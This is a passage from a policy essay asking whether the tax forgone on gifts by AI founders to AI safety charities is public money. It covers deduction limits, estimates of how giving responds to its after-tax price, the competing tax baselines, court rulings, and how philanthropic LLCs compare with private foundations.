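Donors who have pledged to give away most of their money may say that 3 cents is the right figure for them, because charity would have received the shares eventually. A critic can fairly object that this compares one tax-free gift with another, since a bequest to charity also escapes the estate tax. The rows about spending and heirs are more relevant to what the government gives up because the money goes to charity at all. Nobody can observe whether a particular founder would otherwise have spent the money or left it to heirs, so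 an estimate should usually be a range.

#### Applying this to AI donors

Anthropic's co-founders own about $20 billion of shares each, on average, and have pledged to give away 80% of them. Suppose one of them gave $16 billion at once, sold the remaining $4 billion over the next few years, and had little other income. The 30% limit would allow at most $1.2 billion of deductions, since giving away most of the shares would leave the founder with much less income to deduct the gift from. Because that income would be capital gains, the deductions would save the founder about $230 million in tax, or 1.4% of the gift.

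The whole $112 billion pledge would cost the government $82 billion at 73 cents on the dollar, but about $1.6 billion at 1.4 cents. Most of the difference is tax that the founders would have owed only if they had sold the shares or left them to their families.

The limits probably matter for Tuna and Moskovitz as well. If the $6.1 billion that Good Ventures received up to June 2024 was all listed shares, they would have needed more than $30 billion of income to deduct all of it in the years when they could claim the deductions. Most of their wealth is in shares they haven't sold, so their income has probably been too low for that, and some of the deductions have probably expired or will.

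A founder with a very large income in the year of the gift is in a different position. The Institute for Policy Studies' newsletter reports that Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion of Tesla shares to his foundation in 2021 and puts the federal tax benefits at about $4.6 billion, "almost exactly 30 percent" of his income. This seems to confuse the deduction with the tax it saved, because the 30% limit applies to the deduction. If Musk deducted $4.6 billion at the 37% rate then in force, he saved about $1.7 billion of income tax. That is still 30% of the gift, ten times the rate for the founder with $50 million. (The limit for shares given to a private foundation is 20%, so he may have had to spread the deduction over more than one year.)

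### What the deduction costs the government

The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of tax laws for Congress, puts the cost of the charitable deduction at $78 billion in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026) uses the same figure and adds estimates for two tax breaks that the figure leaves out. Taxing nonprofits' investment income at the corporate rate would have raised about $12 billion in 2022, not counting religious organizations. Deductions for bequests cost between $13 billion and $20 billion, based on estate tax returns from 2023. The three estimates total somewhat more than $100 billion a year, though they are for different years.

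The Institute for Policy Studies reached a similar total of about $111 billion for 2022. Its newsletter suggests that the true cost is probably "several hundreds of billions of dollars" a year once capital gains and estate taxes are fully counted, which is hard to believe. Individuals gave about $390 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Even if all of it had been shares with a cost basis of zero that the donors were about to sell, the lost capital gains tax at 20% would have been $78 billion, bringing the total to less than $200 billion. The estate tax could not easily make up the difference, because only 0.07% of people who die leave an estate that owes any.

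The $78 billion is also not what the government would collect if it abolished the deduction. The U.S. Treasury's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027* explains that such estimates assume people would not change their behavior. In practice, some donors would give less and use the money for other things, and others would switch to the standard deduction, the flat amount that anyone can subtract from income instead of itemizing. The Tax Foundation's *Eliminate the Charitable Contributions Deduction* estimates that repeal would raise $481 billion over ten years, or $48 billion a year. The ten-year estimate falls to $331 billion after allowing for effects on the wider economy.

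No official estimate separates AI safety from other causes. Even if one did, it would be a poor guide to any single donor, for the reasons in the founder example.

### How much giving depends on the tax break

Economists treat the after-tax cost of a gift as its price. Each extra dollar an itemizing donor gives reduces their tax by a dollar times their marginal tax rate (Bakija 2013, *Tax Policy and Philanthropy*). If a donor saves 35 cents in tax on each extra dollar, the price of giving that dollar is 65 cents.

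The price elasticity of giving is the percentage change in gifts when this price rises by 1%. At an elasticity of −1, donors spend the same amount of their own money whatever the price, so charities gain as much as the government loses. Charities gain less than the government loses if the elasticity is closer to zero, and more if it is further from zero. The economist Martin Feldstein proposed this test in 1975, and *How Tax Policy Affects Charitable Giving* quotes his definition: the additional contributions that charities receive "per dollar of potential tax revenue forgone by the Treasury."

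Measuring the elasticity is hard because people with high tax rates also have high incomes, and people with high incomes would give more anyway. Donors can also shift gifts between years. Someone who expects a lower tax rate next year has a reason to give now, and researchers who don't account for this would mistake the change in timing for extra giving.

In *Dynamic Income, Progressive Taxes, and the Timing of Charitable Contributions* (1995), William Randolph tried to separate donors' responses to temporary and lasting changes in the price of giving. He followed the same American taxpayers from 1979 to 1988, a period with two big changes in tax rates. Giving responded strongly to temporary price changes, with an elasticity of −1.55, but much less to lasting ones, at −0.51. His estimates suggest that much of the apparent response to tax breaks came from donors changing when they gave.

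Gerald Auten, Holger Sieg and Charles Clotfelter came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Charitable Giving, Income, and Taxes* (2002). They used similar tax returns, extended to 1993, but a different statistical method for separating lasting changes from temporary ones. They estimated elasticities of −0.79 to −1.26 for lasting changes and smaller ones for temporary changes.

More recent estimates still differ widely. In *More Giving or More Givers?* (2020), Miguel Almunia and colleagues studied British tax returns around a large tax reform and found a total elasticity of about −0.3. In *Do Tax Incentives Affect Charitable Contributions?* (2016), Nicolas Duquette used the amounts American charities received, rather than the amounts donors reported, and found an elasticity of about −4. Duquette also found that the response varied a great deal between types of charity, so an average across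 all of them may be a poor guide to AI safety groups.

The next table converts the middle of this range into dollar amounts, assuming a constant elasticity and a donor who saves 35 cents in tax on every dollar given.

| Elasticity | Extra giving per dollar of tax forgone | Share of gifts that would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (Almunia and colleagues) | 35 cents | 88% |
| −0.51 (Randolph) | 56 cents | 80% |
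| −0.79 (Auten and colleagues, low) | 82 cents | 71% |
| −1.26 (Auten and colleagues, high) | $1.20 | 58% |

On every one of these estimates, most deductible giving would have happened without the deduction.

The estate tax may matter too. *Ways and Means Charitable Sector Provisions* (2025), a briefing from the charity coalition Independent Sector, points out that charitable bequests fell by 37% in 2010, when the estate tax lapsed for a year. This is weak evidence at best, because a few enormous estates account for much of the money in any year, so the total depends heavily on who dies.

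Collins and colleagues report that rich donors put record sums into donor-advised funds before the new limits on deductions took effect. The rush shows that these donors pay attention to tax, but they might otherwise have given much of that money in later years.

None of these studies isolates founders with billions in shares and modest incomes, for whom the effect of the income tax deduction may be simpler. The founder with $50 million of income gets the same deduction for giving $90 million as for giving $1 billion, so the deduction offers no reason to give more than $90 million. Any tax incentive to give the other $910 million has to come from capital gains or estate tax.

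If the aim is to increase giving, this incentive is badly designed. Schizer (2009), in *Subsidizing Charitable Contributions*, argues that a subsidy meant to encourage generosity should target marginal contributions, the gifts that donors would not otherwise make. For this founder, the deduction does the opposite and rewards only the first dollars given.

### Gifts that would have happened anyway

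If billionaires would give without a tax break, as critics often say, the break wastes money. But that does not help the case for giving the public a say over their gifts, and may weaken it.

Suppose the founder would have given the full $1 billion without a deduction. The deduction then adds nothing to the charity's funds, and the founder keeps the $31 million in forgone tax. That money pays for whatever the founder does with it, such as buying a house, and not for any of the charity's work. Taxpayers still have good reason to be annoyed, and to ask Congress to end or shrink the deduction.

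If the founder gave more because of the deduction, the complaint that the deduction wastes money is weaker, since the government got some extra giving in return for the lost revenue. Taxpayers can then say that some of the grants exist because of them, which is a much better starting point for claiming a say.

So a critic can't make both complaints in full about the same dollar. At Randolph's elasticity, donors give about 20 cents of each dollar because of the deduction, and a claim based on having made the grants possible would cover only those 20 cents.

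A critic could reply that it doesn't matter whether the public's money was needed. If two funders each pay half the cost of a project that either would have covered alone, both would expect to be consulted. That is reasonable when both have paid, but the second step of the argument, that a government pays for something by collecting less tax, is disputed.

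## Deciding whether forgone tax is public money

When a donor saves $35 in tax by giving $100 to an AI safety charity, the Treasury collects $35 less than it would have if the donor had kept the money. Step 2 of the tax-subsidy argument is that this $35 was public money. Whether that is true depends on how much tax the donor should have owed, which tax scholars have argued about for more than fifty years.

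### Tax breaks as spending

Critics of the deduction take much of their vocabulary from Stanley Surrey, a Harvard law professor who ran tax policy at the US Treasury in the 1960s. In a 1967 speech, Surrey complained that Congress was running large spending programs through the tax code, which kept them out of the budget. He called them tax expenditures. The Treasury soon began to publish a list of them, and the $78 billion estimate for the charitable deduction comes from the list that Congress's tax staff now produce.

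Anyone deciding what belongs on such a list has to choose a baseline. Surrey's was close to a definition that economists had used for decades, in which a person's income is what they consume in a year plus any growth in their wealth. The costs of earning income don't count, so a shopkeeper owes no tax on what she spends on stock. But a gift to charity isn't a cost of earning income. Surrey saw it as something the donor chose to do with income, like taking a holiday, so the tax on that income was due either way. A rule that cancels the tax has the same effect as collecting it and returning it to the donor.

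On this reading, the deduction is a matching grant that gives a higher match to donors in higher tax brackets. When a donor in the top bracket gives $100, the donor puts in $65 and the government adds $35, or 54 cents for each dollar of the donor's own. If a donor in the 12% bracket makes the same gift and itemizes, the donor puts in $88 and the government adds $12, or 14 cents for each dollar. Congress would struggle to pass that formula as a direct spending program. It would also have to explain why the program funded churches and why nobody in government compared the projects before funding them.

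The law professor William Andrews argued in a 1972 article that the deduction isn't a form of spending. He listed these problems in the same article and called them "devastating criticisms". He thought they would make the deduction indefensible if it were spending.

### Money the donor does not consume

Parachin (2013), in *The Charitable Contributions Deduction*, explains that Andrews thought the purpose of an income tax was to move resources from private consumption and saving to public uses. Andrews therefore believed the tax should fall on what people save or privately consume. He defined private consumption as the use of goods and services that one household can enjoy only by keeping them from others, such as a meal or a house.

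The people who eat a food bank's food consume it, rather than the donor, so if anyone should pay tax on it, they should, at their own low rates. A donor to medical research has paid for something that many people can benefit from at once. Both donors have voluntarily given up private consumption, which the tax would have made them do. The deduction then measures income correctly, as the shopkeeper's deduction for stock does. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Why is Charitable Activity Tax-Protected?* gives a blunt version of the popular argument, that a charitable gift doesn't count as the donor's income and the state has no claim to it.

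Andrews also compared gifts of money with gifts of time. Suppose one engineer spends a weekend working unpaid for an AI safety nonprofit, while another spends it on paid work and donates the pay. The nonprofit gains about as much from each, and neither engineer is any richer. The government doesn't tax volunteers on the wages they could have earned, so the first engineer owes no tax on the weekend. Without a deduction, the second would owe tax on the donated pay.

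AI safety research fits Andrews's definition fairly well. If a grant helps prevent an accident with an AI system, the donor can't keep the benefit from anyone else. Gifts to an opera house fit less well, because the donors often attend the performances.

Economists' standard objection is that people give because they would rather give than keep the money, so giving is a kind of consumption too. The Tax Foundation asks how a $50 donation to United Way differs from $50 spent on an opera ticket. Another critic, John Colombo, compares a gift to the Red Cross with a bag of Ruffles chips. This objection proves very little, because it makes every voluntary use of money consumption by definition. Parachin also reasonably doubts that the satisfaction of an altruistic act is the same as that of eating chips.

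Andrews said his argument would hold even if charities produced things quite unlike what the government would buy. Parachin objects, more convincingly, that if donations are supposed to replace taxes, the two have to fund roughly similar things. Someone who donates to research on deceptive AI models has a good claim to have replaced some of their taxes if the public wanted that research and would otherwise have gone short of it, but a much weaker claim if most voters would have spent the money on roads.

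The history of the deduction doesn't settle whether forgone tax is public money. The Tax Foundation quotes a senator from the 1917 debates to show that Congress mainly wanted to support charities, which points toward a subsidy. But Brody and Tyler (2012), in *How Public Is Private Philanthropy?*, say that Congress worried high wartime tax rates would stop generous people from giving, and that it left almost no evidence of any bargain beyond the text of the law. Besides, legislators can have mixed motives for passing a rule that also measures income correctly.

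### One $100 gift on two baselines

Suppose a donor in the top bracket earns an extra $100 in salary and gives all of it to an AI safety charity. The tax rate is 37%, but under the limit that took effect in 2026 the deduction saves only $35, so the donor still pays $2. (The example ignores the new floor on deductions.)

| | Surrey's baseline | Andrews's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the $100 should count as income | $100 | $0 |
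| Tax that should be due | $37 | $0 |
| Tax the donor pays | $2 | $2 |
| Conclusion | A $35 subsidy | No subsidy, and a $2 tax on giving |

The charity gets $100 and the Treasury gets $2 on either baseline. If Congress repealed the deduction, a follower of Surrey would say it had ended a grant program, while a follower of Andrews would say it had started taxing donors on money they give away.

No further fact about the gift can show whether Surrey's or Andrews's baseline is right. Kahn and Lehman (1992), in *Tax Expenditure Budgets*, argue that several concepts of income are plausible and that choosing one is a political decision. They complain that official lists of tax expenditures give an illusion of scientific precision. Parachin agrees that both baselines are choices, and suspects that Andrews's baseline appeals to people who want the government to leave charities alone. Equally, anyone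 who wants more control over charities has a reason to prefer Surrey's.

#### A gift of shares

The donor in the table gave away salary, but the founders of AI companies mostly give shares. Gifts of shares are subsidized even under Andrews's baseline.

A founder might earn $100 in salary and spend it, and also give a charity $100 of listed shares that cost nothing to acquire. Andrews's baseline taxes only what the founder consumes, so the shares should not affect the tax bill, and the founder should pay $37 on the salary. But the founder can deduct the shares' full value from the salary, even though the gain on them never counted as income. This deduction cuts the tax bill to $2.

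On Andrews's own terms, that is a $35 subsidy for the founder's private spending. On Surrey's baseline the subsidy is $55, because it also includes the $20 of capital gains tax the founder would have paid on selling the shares.

A founder who wants to call the gift untaxable private money therefore has to give up either Andrews's argument or part of the deduction. This concession is small for the very largest gifts, because the donor can use only a little of the deduction. The founder who gave $1 billion on an income of $50 million could save only about 3 cents in tax per dollar given.

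#### The charity's own exemption

Whether the exemption is a subsidy matters most for the OpenAI Foundation, which got very little of its wealth from deductible gifts. Herzig and Brunson (2017), in *Let Prophets Be (Non) Profits*, argue that it isn't one. They follow the tax scholar Boris Bittker, who saw the corporate income tax as an indirect tax on a company's owners. A charity has no owners, so there is nobody to tax. But they regard the donor's deduction as a subsidy, and say few scholars still dispute this.

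Brody and Tyler point out that the Joint Committee on Taxation makes the same distinction. Its list of tax expenditures includes the deduction but treats charities' exemption as part of the normal tax system. If the OpenAI Foundation sold $10 billion of shares that had cost it almost nothing, it would save about $2.1 billion in tax compared with an ordinary company, and none of that saving would count as a tax expenditure.

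Other scholars disagree. Daniel Halperin, for one, has argued that the exemption is a subsidy, mainly because charities can invest an endowment without paying tax on the returns. That seems right for a foundation that holds its wealth for decades, since anyone else who saved for that long would eventually pay tax on the gains. But a critic of the OpenAI Foundation still has to rely on the exemption, whose status as a subsidy is more doubtful.

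### Murphy and Nagel on pre-tax income

Surrey and Andrews both ask what share of a person's income the government should tax. In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), the philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel question the belief, which underlies much public argument about tax, that people own their pre-tax income and the government then takes some of it.

They argue that what people earn depends on contracts, courts, company law and a stable currency, which a government has to provide and can't provide without taxes. Nobody could have earned their present pre-tax income in a world with no taxes, so the pre-tax figure on a payslip is only a step in a calculation. On this view, people own whatever the whole legal system, including its taxes, leaves them with. They conclude that it makes no sense to judge a tax by how much it takes from a person's "own" money, and that the right question is whether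 the whole system is fair.

This weakens the donor's most natural reply to a critic. In the story about George Soros, he insisted that the foundation's money was his to spend as he liked. If he meant that he owned his fortune before any tax law applied to it, Murphy and Nagel would say that no such fortune existed. Anthropic's co-founders hold shares worth about $140 billion partly because the state enforces shareholders' rights and protects the company's trade secrets. They can still say that the money is legally theirs under the current rules, but that doesn't show that the rules are fair.

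But the junior employee's argument to Soros, that half the money would have been in the Treasury, has a problem too. Calling tax "forgone" means comparing the actual tax code with some baseline, and he assumed that the true baseline was a code without the deduction. If pre-tax income has no special moral standing, neither does the tax that Congress might have charged but didn't.

A commenter on Slate Star Codex's review of Reich's *Just Giving* made the same point with a story from a former job setting prices for an insurer. When a marketing executive asked for bigger discounts to advertise, the commenter replied that the company could double its base rates and offer everyone 50% off, so customers would pay the same as before. In the commenter's view, Congress sets tax rates and deductions together in the same way, so the deduction deprives nobody of revenue. Reich replied that he disagreed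 and referred the commenter to the literature on tax expenditures.

The story works only if everyone gets the discount. If two people earn the same salary, and one gives away her last $100 while the other spends it on clothes, the first pays $2 in tax on that money and the second pays $37. That $35 difference exists whichever baseline is used, and for the government to raise the same revenue, other people must pay a little more.

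Murphy and Nagel would ask whether the difference is fair, which is a sensible question about any tax break. Critics could use it to argue a more modest version of step 2, that the law favors some uses of money at other people's expense and the public is owed a reason. That claim is much weaker than saying that $35 of the gift belongs to the public.

Libertarians who think property rights exist before any state reject Murphy and Nagel's starting point, and can still say the whole $100 was the donor's. They then object to income tax in general, and the charitable deduction is a small part of that disagreement.

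### What American courts have decided

Judges have described tax breaks for charities both as government grants and as private money that the government left alone.

| Case | What the court decided | How judges described the tax break |
|---|---|---|
| Walz v. Tax Commission (1970) | New York City could exempt churches from property tax | Justice Brennan, agreeing with the result: an exemption helps only "passively", unlike a subsidy |
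| Regan v. Taxation With Representation (1983) | Congress could deny tax-deductible gifts to a group that did substantial lobbying | An exemption works much like a cash grant |
| Bob Jones University v. United States (1983) | The tax authority could revoke the exemption of a racially discriminatory university | Other taxpayers become "indirect and vicarious 'donors'" |
| Arizona Christian School Tuition Organization v. Winn (2011) | Taxpayers could not sue over a state tax credit for gifts toward private school scholarships | Donors spend their own money |
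| Buettner-Hartsoe v. Baltimore Lutheran High School Association (2024) | Tax exemption alone did not bring a private school under a federal law against sex discrimination | The school keeps its own money, and no funds change hands |

The US Supreme Court decided the first four cases. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for five states from Maryland to South Carolina, decided the last.

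Critics of foundations get their best quotations from the two decisions the Court issued a day apart in 1983. In Regan, the justices wrote that a tax exemption "has much the same effect as a cash grant", although a footnote added that exemptions and grants are not identical in every respect. But the ruling was narrow. Taxation With Representation could still lobby as a tax-exempt 501(c)(4) group, but without deductible gifts, because Congress had chosen not to support lobbying in that way.

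In Bob Jones, the Court concluded that a charity must serve a public purpose and not act "contrary to established public policy." That rules out some charities but gives taxpayers no choice among the rest. In a separate opinion, Justice Powell objected to the idea that charities exist to carry out government-approved policies. Herzig and Brunson think the Court confused the exemption with the deduction. They would let an offensive charity keep its exemption but deny its donors the deduction.

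Defenders of foundations prefer Winn. The Arizona tax credit in that case cut a donor's tax bill by a dollar for every dollar given, so a gift within the credit's limit cost the donor nothing. If forgone tax is ever public money, it should have been in that case. But five of the nine justices held that the donors "spend their own money, not money the State has collected." Justice Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, called this a distinction "in search of a difference."

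The majority's language helps donors, but the ruling was only about who may sue. The Court did not decide whether the credit was constitutional, or say that Congress or a state must treat tax breaks as private money when writing laws.

The Buettner-Hartsoe case came closest to testing whether a tax break makes a charity answerable as if it had taken public funds. Five former students said their school near Baltimore had ignored reports of sexual assault and harassment. They sued under Title IX, which applies to education programs "receiving Federal financial assistance." The school took no federal grants, so the courts had to decide whether its tax exemption counted as assistance. A district court ruled for the students in 2022, and the Fourth Circuit reversed that ruling in March 2024.

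Bart (2025), in *Exempt but Not Immune*, explains the Fourth Circuit's reasoning and argues that it was wrong. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that a college came under Title IX because its students paid with federal grants. In 1986 it held that airlines do not receive federal aid merely because they use runways that federal grants helped build. The Fourth Circuit decided that an exempt school was more like the airlines, since it benefits from a tax rule but never takes in federal money. Bart replies that the runway case depended on whom Congress meant to help. Congress meant the grants to help airports, not airlines, but it certainly means the exemption to help charities.

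Bart has the better explanation of the runway case. But the students also needed to show that the school was "receiving" something, and it is a stretch to say that someone receives money that never leaves their own account.

Similar laws ban discrimination by race, age or disability in any program that receives federal assistance, not just in schools. If tax exemption had counted as federal assistance, these laws could have covered an AI safety charity that had never applied for a government grant.

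In Davis v. Winston Preparatory School, decided in June 2025, a federal court in New York reached the same conclusion as the Fourth Circuit. The law firm LCW describes this as the majority view among federal courts. But another firm, Faegre Drinker, notes that the Fourth Circuit's ruling does not bind anyone outside its own states, and that the Supreme Court could still take up the question. In California, where many AI safety charities are based, a district court decided in 2022 that tax exemption does count as federal assistance.

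The courts in these cases never held that donated money belongs to the public. The Supreme Court described tax breaks as subsidies when a charity was resisting a condition that Congress or the tax authority had already attached to one. Private citizens mostly lost when they argued that the tax break itself created new rights or duties. These rulings give some support to the weak version of the argument, that the public may set conditions, and almost none to the strong version.

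### Brody and Tyler's case against "public money"

Brody and Tyler have written the fullest legal reply to the public money claim. They are not neutral, since the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, suggested and supported the work, and Tyler was a vice president of the Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation when they wrote it. The Roundtable says it put no restrictions on the content, and readers can check most of the legal claims against the cases. Foundations have also paid for research on all sides of this debate. For example, the Gates Foundation helped fund the project that published Parachin's paper.

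Brody and Tyler were responding to demands like one made in 2008, when the governor of Missouri tried to make a private foundation spend 80% of its grant budget on state health programs, arguing that its assets "rightly belong to Missouri taxpayers." They argue that a government needs some other reason to regulate foundations, not that it may never regulate them.

Their main argument is that donors and charities have already done what they agreed to do in return for the tax breaks. A charity promises to use its money for charitable purposes, keep insiders from profiting and file public reports. Congress asked for nothing else, so nobody can later claim that the charity also owes the public a role in choosing its grants. This is a good reply to an activist who thinks that such a duty already exists, but a much weaker one to someone who wants Congress to change the terms for future gifts, as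 most of Reich's proposals would.

Brody and Tyler also argue that when a donor taxed at 35% gives $100, at most $35 can be public, and the other $65 "is clearly 'private money.'" Most of a foundation's assets are therefore private unless tax rates stay above 50% for a long time. But this calculation leaves out capital gains and estate taxes, which can reduce the private share to $27. Brody and Tyler add that even a majority share would not give the government a shareholder's rights, because donors to a charity don't get those rights either. A donor who pays for 90% of a charity's budget has no legal vote unless the charity's rules provide one.

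Their comparison with government contractors is harder to answer. Boeing takes large sums directly from the Department of Defense and has to follow the terms of each contract, but nobody infers that its assets are public or that voters should decide which airliner it builds next. It would be strange if a foundation that had never received a government check owed the public more control than Boeing does.

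Some of the confusion arises because "public money" used to have a milder meaning. *Respecting Foundation and Charity Autonomy* (Brody and Tyler, 2010) quotes Merrimon Cuninggim, who ran the Danforth Foundation and called its assets "public money" in 1972. He meant that the money no longer belonged to the donor and had to serve the public, but he still thought private trustees should decide how to spend it. In that sense, Good Ventures' $7.9 billion is also public money, and would be even if Tuna and Moskovitz had never deducted any of it.

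### Other tax breaks

If a tax break makes money partly public, it should do so for everyone who gets one. The blogger Scott Alexander made this point with a parody in his Slate Star Codex review, keeping Reich's structure and many of his sentences but replacing "charity" with "books". In the parody, the state subsidizes books because authors deduct what they pay to editors and agents. Authors answer to nobody and are richer than average, and the deduction is worth most to those in the highest tax brackets. Its conclusion is that writing a mediocre book "squanders assets that are partially the public's."

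Alexander agreed with many of Reich's individual points, including some of his criticisms of the deduction, but objected to a style of argument that could condemn almost any activity. He also admitted that one of his jokes was unfair, because a dead author has influence only if living people choose to read the book, whereas the law enforces a dead donor's instructions.

The joke about editors is also unfair, for a reason Alexander doesn't mention. An author pays an editor in order to earn money from the book, so both Surrey and Andrews would subtract that cost before measuring income. Like the deduction for the shopkeeper's stock, the deduction for editing isn't a subsidy on either baseline. The only tax break in the parody that closely matches the charitable deduction is the one that lets many self-employed authors deduct up to 20% of their business profits, whatever they spend. Official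 lists do count that as a tax expenditure.

Tyler makes the same argument in a separate reply to Reich. He says that Reich's reasoning applies to every deduction and credit, and even to the standard deduction. He goes too far in including the standard deduction, which official lists treat as part of the normal tax system, but many other tax breaks are true tax expenditures. Homeowners deduct mortgage interest, and nobody thinks this gives the public a say over how they furnish their homes. A company that develops AI models can claim a tax credit for research. If forgone tax gave the public a say over a donor's AI safety grants, it would also give the public a say over the experiments that make the models more powerful.

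Critics of foundations could respond that charity is different because its tax break exists for the public's benefit, while the mortgage deduction mostly benefits the homeowner. That explains why the government should check that a charity is charitable. But it doesn't distinguish charity from the research credit, which Congress also justifies by its benefits to the public. For that credit, the government checks that the work counts as research and lets the company choose the topic.

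Reich's own answer in the comments was about donors' power. Anyone can offer the public a book, he wrote, but people return a donor's phone calls because the donor has money to give. This does make philanthropy different from writing, but as Reich accepts, the donor would have that influence without any deduction.

The last option is to accept the comparison and apply the argument to every tax expenditure. This is less absurd than Alexander and Tyler suggest, provided that the public's "say" is modest. Congress already limits the size of the mortgage on which homeowners can deduct interest, and companies have to document their research to claim the research tax credit. Few people find these conditions troubling. A critic could propose similar conditions for the charitable deduction without showing that charity is special, or that forgone tax is public money in any deep sense. But to argue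 that the public should choose a donor's causes, the critic would have to show that charity is special. The most convincing reason offered is the donor's power, which applies equally to someone who gives from fully taxed income.

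## Judging gifts made through an LLC

A founder gets no tax break for moving shares into a philanthropic LLC. Whether the founder gets one later depends on what the LLC does with the money. If it makes grants to AI safety charities, taxpayers may contribute at least as much as they would have through a private foundation, but they may contribute nothing if it pays for lobbying or buys stakes in startups.

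### When the tax break arrives

For income tax purposes, an LLC with one owner is normally treated as the same taxpayer as that owner, who reports its income on a personal return. An LLC with several owners files a partnership return, and each owner pays tax on a share of the income. All these returns are confidential.

The best-known philanthropic LLC is the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), which Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, founded in 2015. In *Disruptive Philanthropy*, the law professor Dana Brakman Reiser (2019) points out that the couple owe income tax on what CZI earns, property tax on its buildings, and sales tax on its purchases. Any part of CZI they still own when they die will be included in their taxable estates.

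The owner gets a deduction only when the LLC gives to a charity, and the same limits apply as if the owner had made the gift personally. The owner gets no charitable deduction for a grant to a 501(c)(4) group, a campaign donation or an investment in a company.

The tax treatment also depends on whether the LLC gives cash or shares. If it sells shares to raise cash, the owner owes capital gains tax on the sale. If it gives listed shares straight to a public charity, nobody pays tax on the gain, and the owner can deduct the full market price. When skeptics suspected an ulterior motive behind CZI, Zuckerberg replied that moving shares into it brought no tax benefit, and that the couple would pay capital gains tax when it sold them. Both statements were accurate, but he didn't mention the tax benefit of having an LLC give shares to a public charity.

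### The same $100 million in a foundation and in an LLC

Suppose two donors each own $100 million of listed shares that cost them nothing, and each has an income of $100 million a year, taxed at the top rate. One puts the shares in a private foundation and the other in an LLC. The foundation and the LLC then each give $5 million of shares a year to AI safety groups that are public charities. The example assumes the shares don't grow or pay dividends, and it ignores the 0.5% floor on deductions.

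The foundation's donor can deduct shares worth up to 20% of income each year, so deducting the whole $100 million takes five years. At 35 cents on the dollar, that saves $7 million a year in tax. The LLC's owner can deduct only the $5 million that reaches charities each year, which saves $1.75 million.

| | Foundation | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax forgone after 1 year, with $5 million granted | $7 million | $1.75 million |
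| After 5 years, with $25 million granted | $35 million | $8.75 million |
| After 20 years, with $100 million granted | $35 million | $35 million |
| Tax due if the vehicle sells all the shares at the start to diversify | $1.4 million | $23.8 million |
| Estate tax if the donor dies after 10 years, with $50 million left | None | Up to $20 million |

After five years, the government has given up $35 million for a foundation that has granted only $25 million. The income tax it gives up for the LLC is never more than 35% of what charities have already received, so the LLC isn't open to the Institute for Policy Studies' complaint that donors get their tax benefit long before charities get the money.

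By year 20 the totals are equal, but the LLC has still cost the government less because the government could collect the tax earlier. At 4% interest, the foundation's deductions are equivalent to a single first-year payment of $32 million, compared with $25 million for the LLC's.

Growth changes the comparison. If the shares grew by 5% a year, both vehicles could give away $5 million a year indefinitely. The foundation's donor would have nothing left to deduct after the fifth year, while the LLC's owner could go on deducting every grant. From year 21, the LLC would have cost more in deductions. On the other hand, its owner would owe full tax on dividends and on any shares it sold, while the foundation would pay only a 1.39% tax on its investment returns. (That is where the $1.4 million in the table comes from. The LLC owner's $23.8 million combines the 20% capital gains tax with the 3.8%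 surtax on investment income.)

An owner can often avoid the large tax bills in the last two rows. The LLC can hold its shares until it gives them away, and the owner can leave the LLC to a charity. In *The Rise of Philanthropy LLCs and the Erosion of the Bargain of 1969*, a short essay based on their book *For-Profit Philanthropy*, Brakman Reiser and Dean report that owners who want to avoid estate tax often plan to leave their LLC to a charity.

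#### When the LLC attracts the larger subsidy

For donors whose fortunes are huge compared with their incomes, an LLC can bring a larger deduction than a foundation. A founder with an income of $50 million who put $1 billion of shares in a private foundation at once would save only about $20 million in income tax, because most of the deduction would expire unused.

Suppose the founder instead puts the shares in an LLC, which gives $50 million of them to public charities every year for 20 years. The founder can deduct $15 million each year, or 30% of income. That saves $5.25 million a year and about $105 million in all, five times as much as with the foundation. (The floor would reduce the total by about $2 million.) Brakman Reiser and Dean call this "staging", and it is one reason they think the tax cost of choosing an LLC is often small.

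The founder could get the same deductions without the LLC, by keeping the shares in a personal account and giving some away each year. But many of the people newly rich from AI are in roughly the founder's position, so an LLC donor has not necessarily had less help from taxpayers than a foundation donor.

#### LLCs that give to donor-advised funds

An owner who wants the deduction sooner can have the LLC give shares to a donor-advised fund and deduct them immediately, within the annual limits.

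Bridgespan found that some donors combine an LLC with a donor-advised fund, and Coefficient Giving's LLC recommends grants that donor-advised funds pay for. CZI has an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which scientists often thank in their papers as "the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative DAF, an advised fund of Silicon Valley Community Foundation." CZI's founders took a deduction in advance for the money granted from this account, though someone who saw only CZI's name on a grant might conclude that they hadn't.

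### Why Chan and Zuckerberg chose an LLC

CZI mainly funds science and education, but it helps show why a rich AI founder might prefer an LLC. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan started it with a pledge of 99% of their wealth. Its early spending included $600 million for Biohub, a nonprofit medical research institute, and it led a $24 million investment round in Andela, a company that trains software engineers in Africa. It also hired David Plouffe, a former adviser to President Obama, to run its political advocacy.

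A private foundation could easily have paid for Biohub. The rest would have been harder, and Brakman Reiser thinks the freedom to combine grants, investments and politics is a large part of an LLC's appeal.

One obstacle to using a foundation was Zuckerberg's control of Facebook. A private foundation and its insiders normally can't together own more than 20% of a company's voting shares, so a foundation with a large block of Facebook stock would have had to sell it by a government deadline or pay heavy penalties. An LLC can hold the shares for as long as its owner likes. In 2016 Facebook planned to issue nonvoting shares that Zuckerberg could give to CZI while keeping his votes. Shareholders sued, and he dropped the plan the next year. The new shares wouldn't have helped a foundation, since it can hold nonvoting stock only if its insiders have no more than 20% of the votes.

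Anthropic's co-founders could run into the same rule. A company they jointly own holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. If all seven gave their shares to one private foundation, the foundation might have to sell most of them within a few years. Seven separate foundations would have less trouble, because each founder's share of the votes is much smaller.

Another obstacle was that a foundation owes a 20% penalty tax on money it spends on lobbying, and the tax rises to 100% if the foundation doesn't get the money back. Managers who knowingly approve the spending can owe a penalty too. An LLC only has to follow the lobbying and campaign finance laws that apply to everyone. For a donor who thinks new laws are the best protection against dangerous AI, this may be the main reason to choose an LLC.

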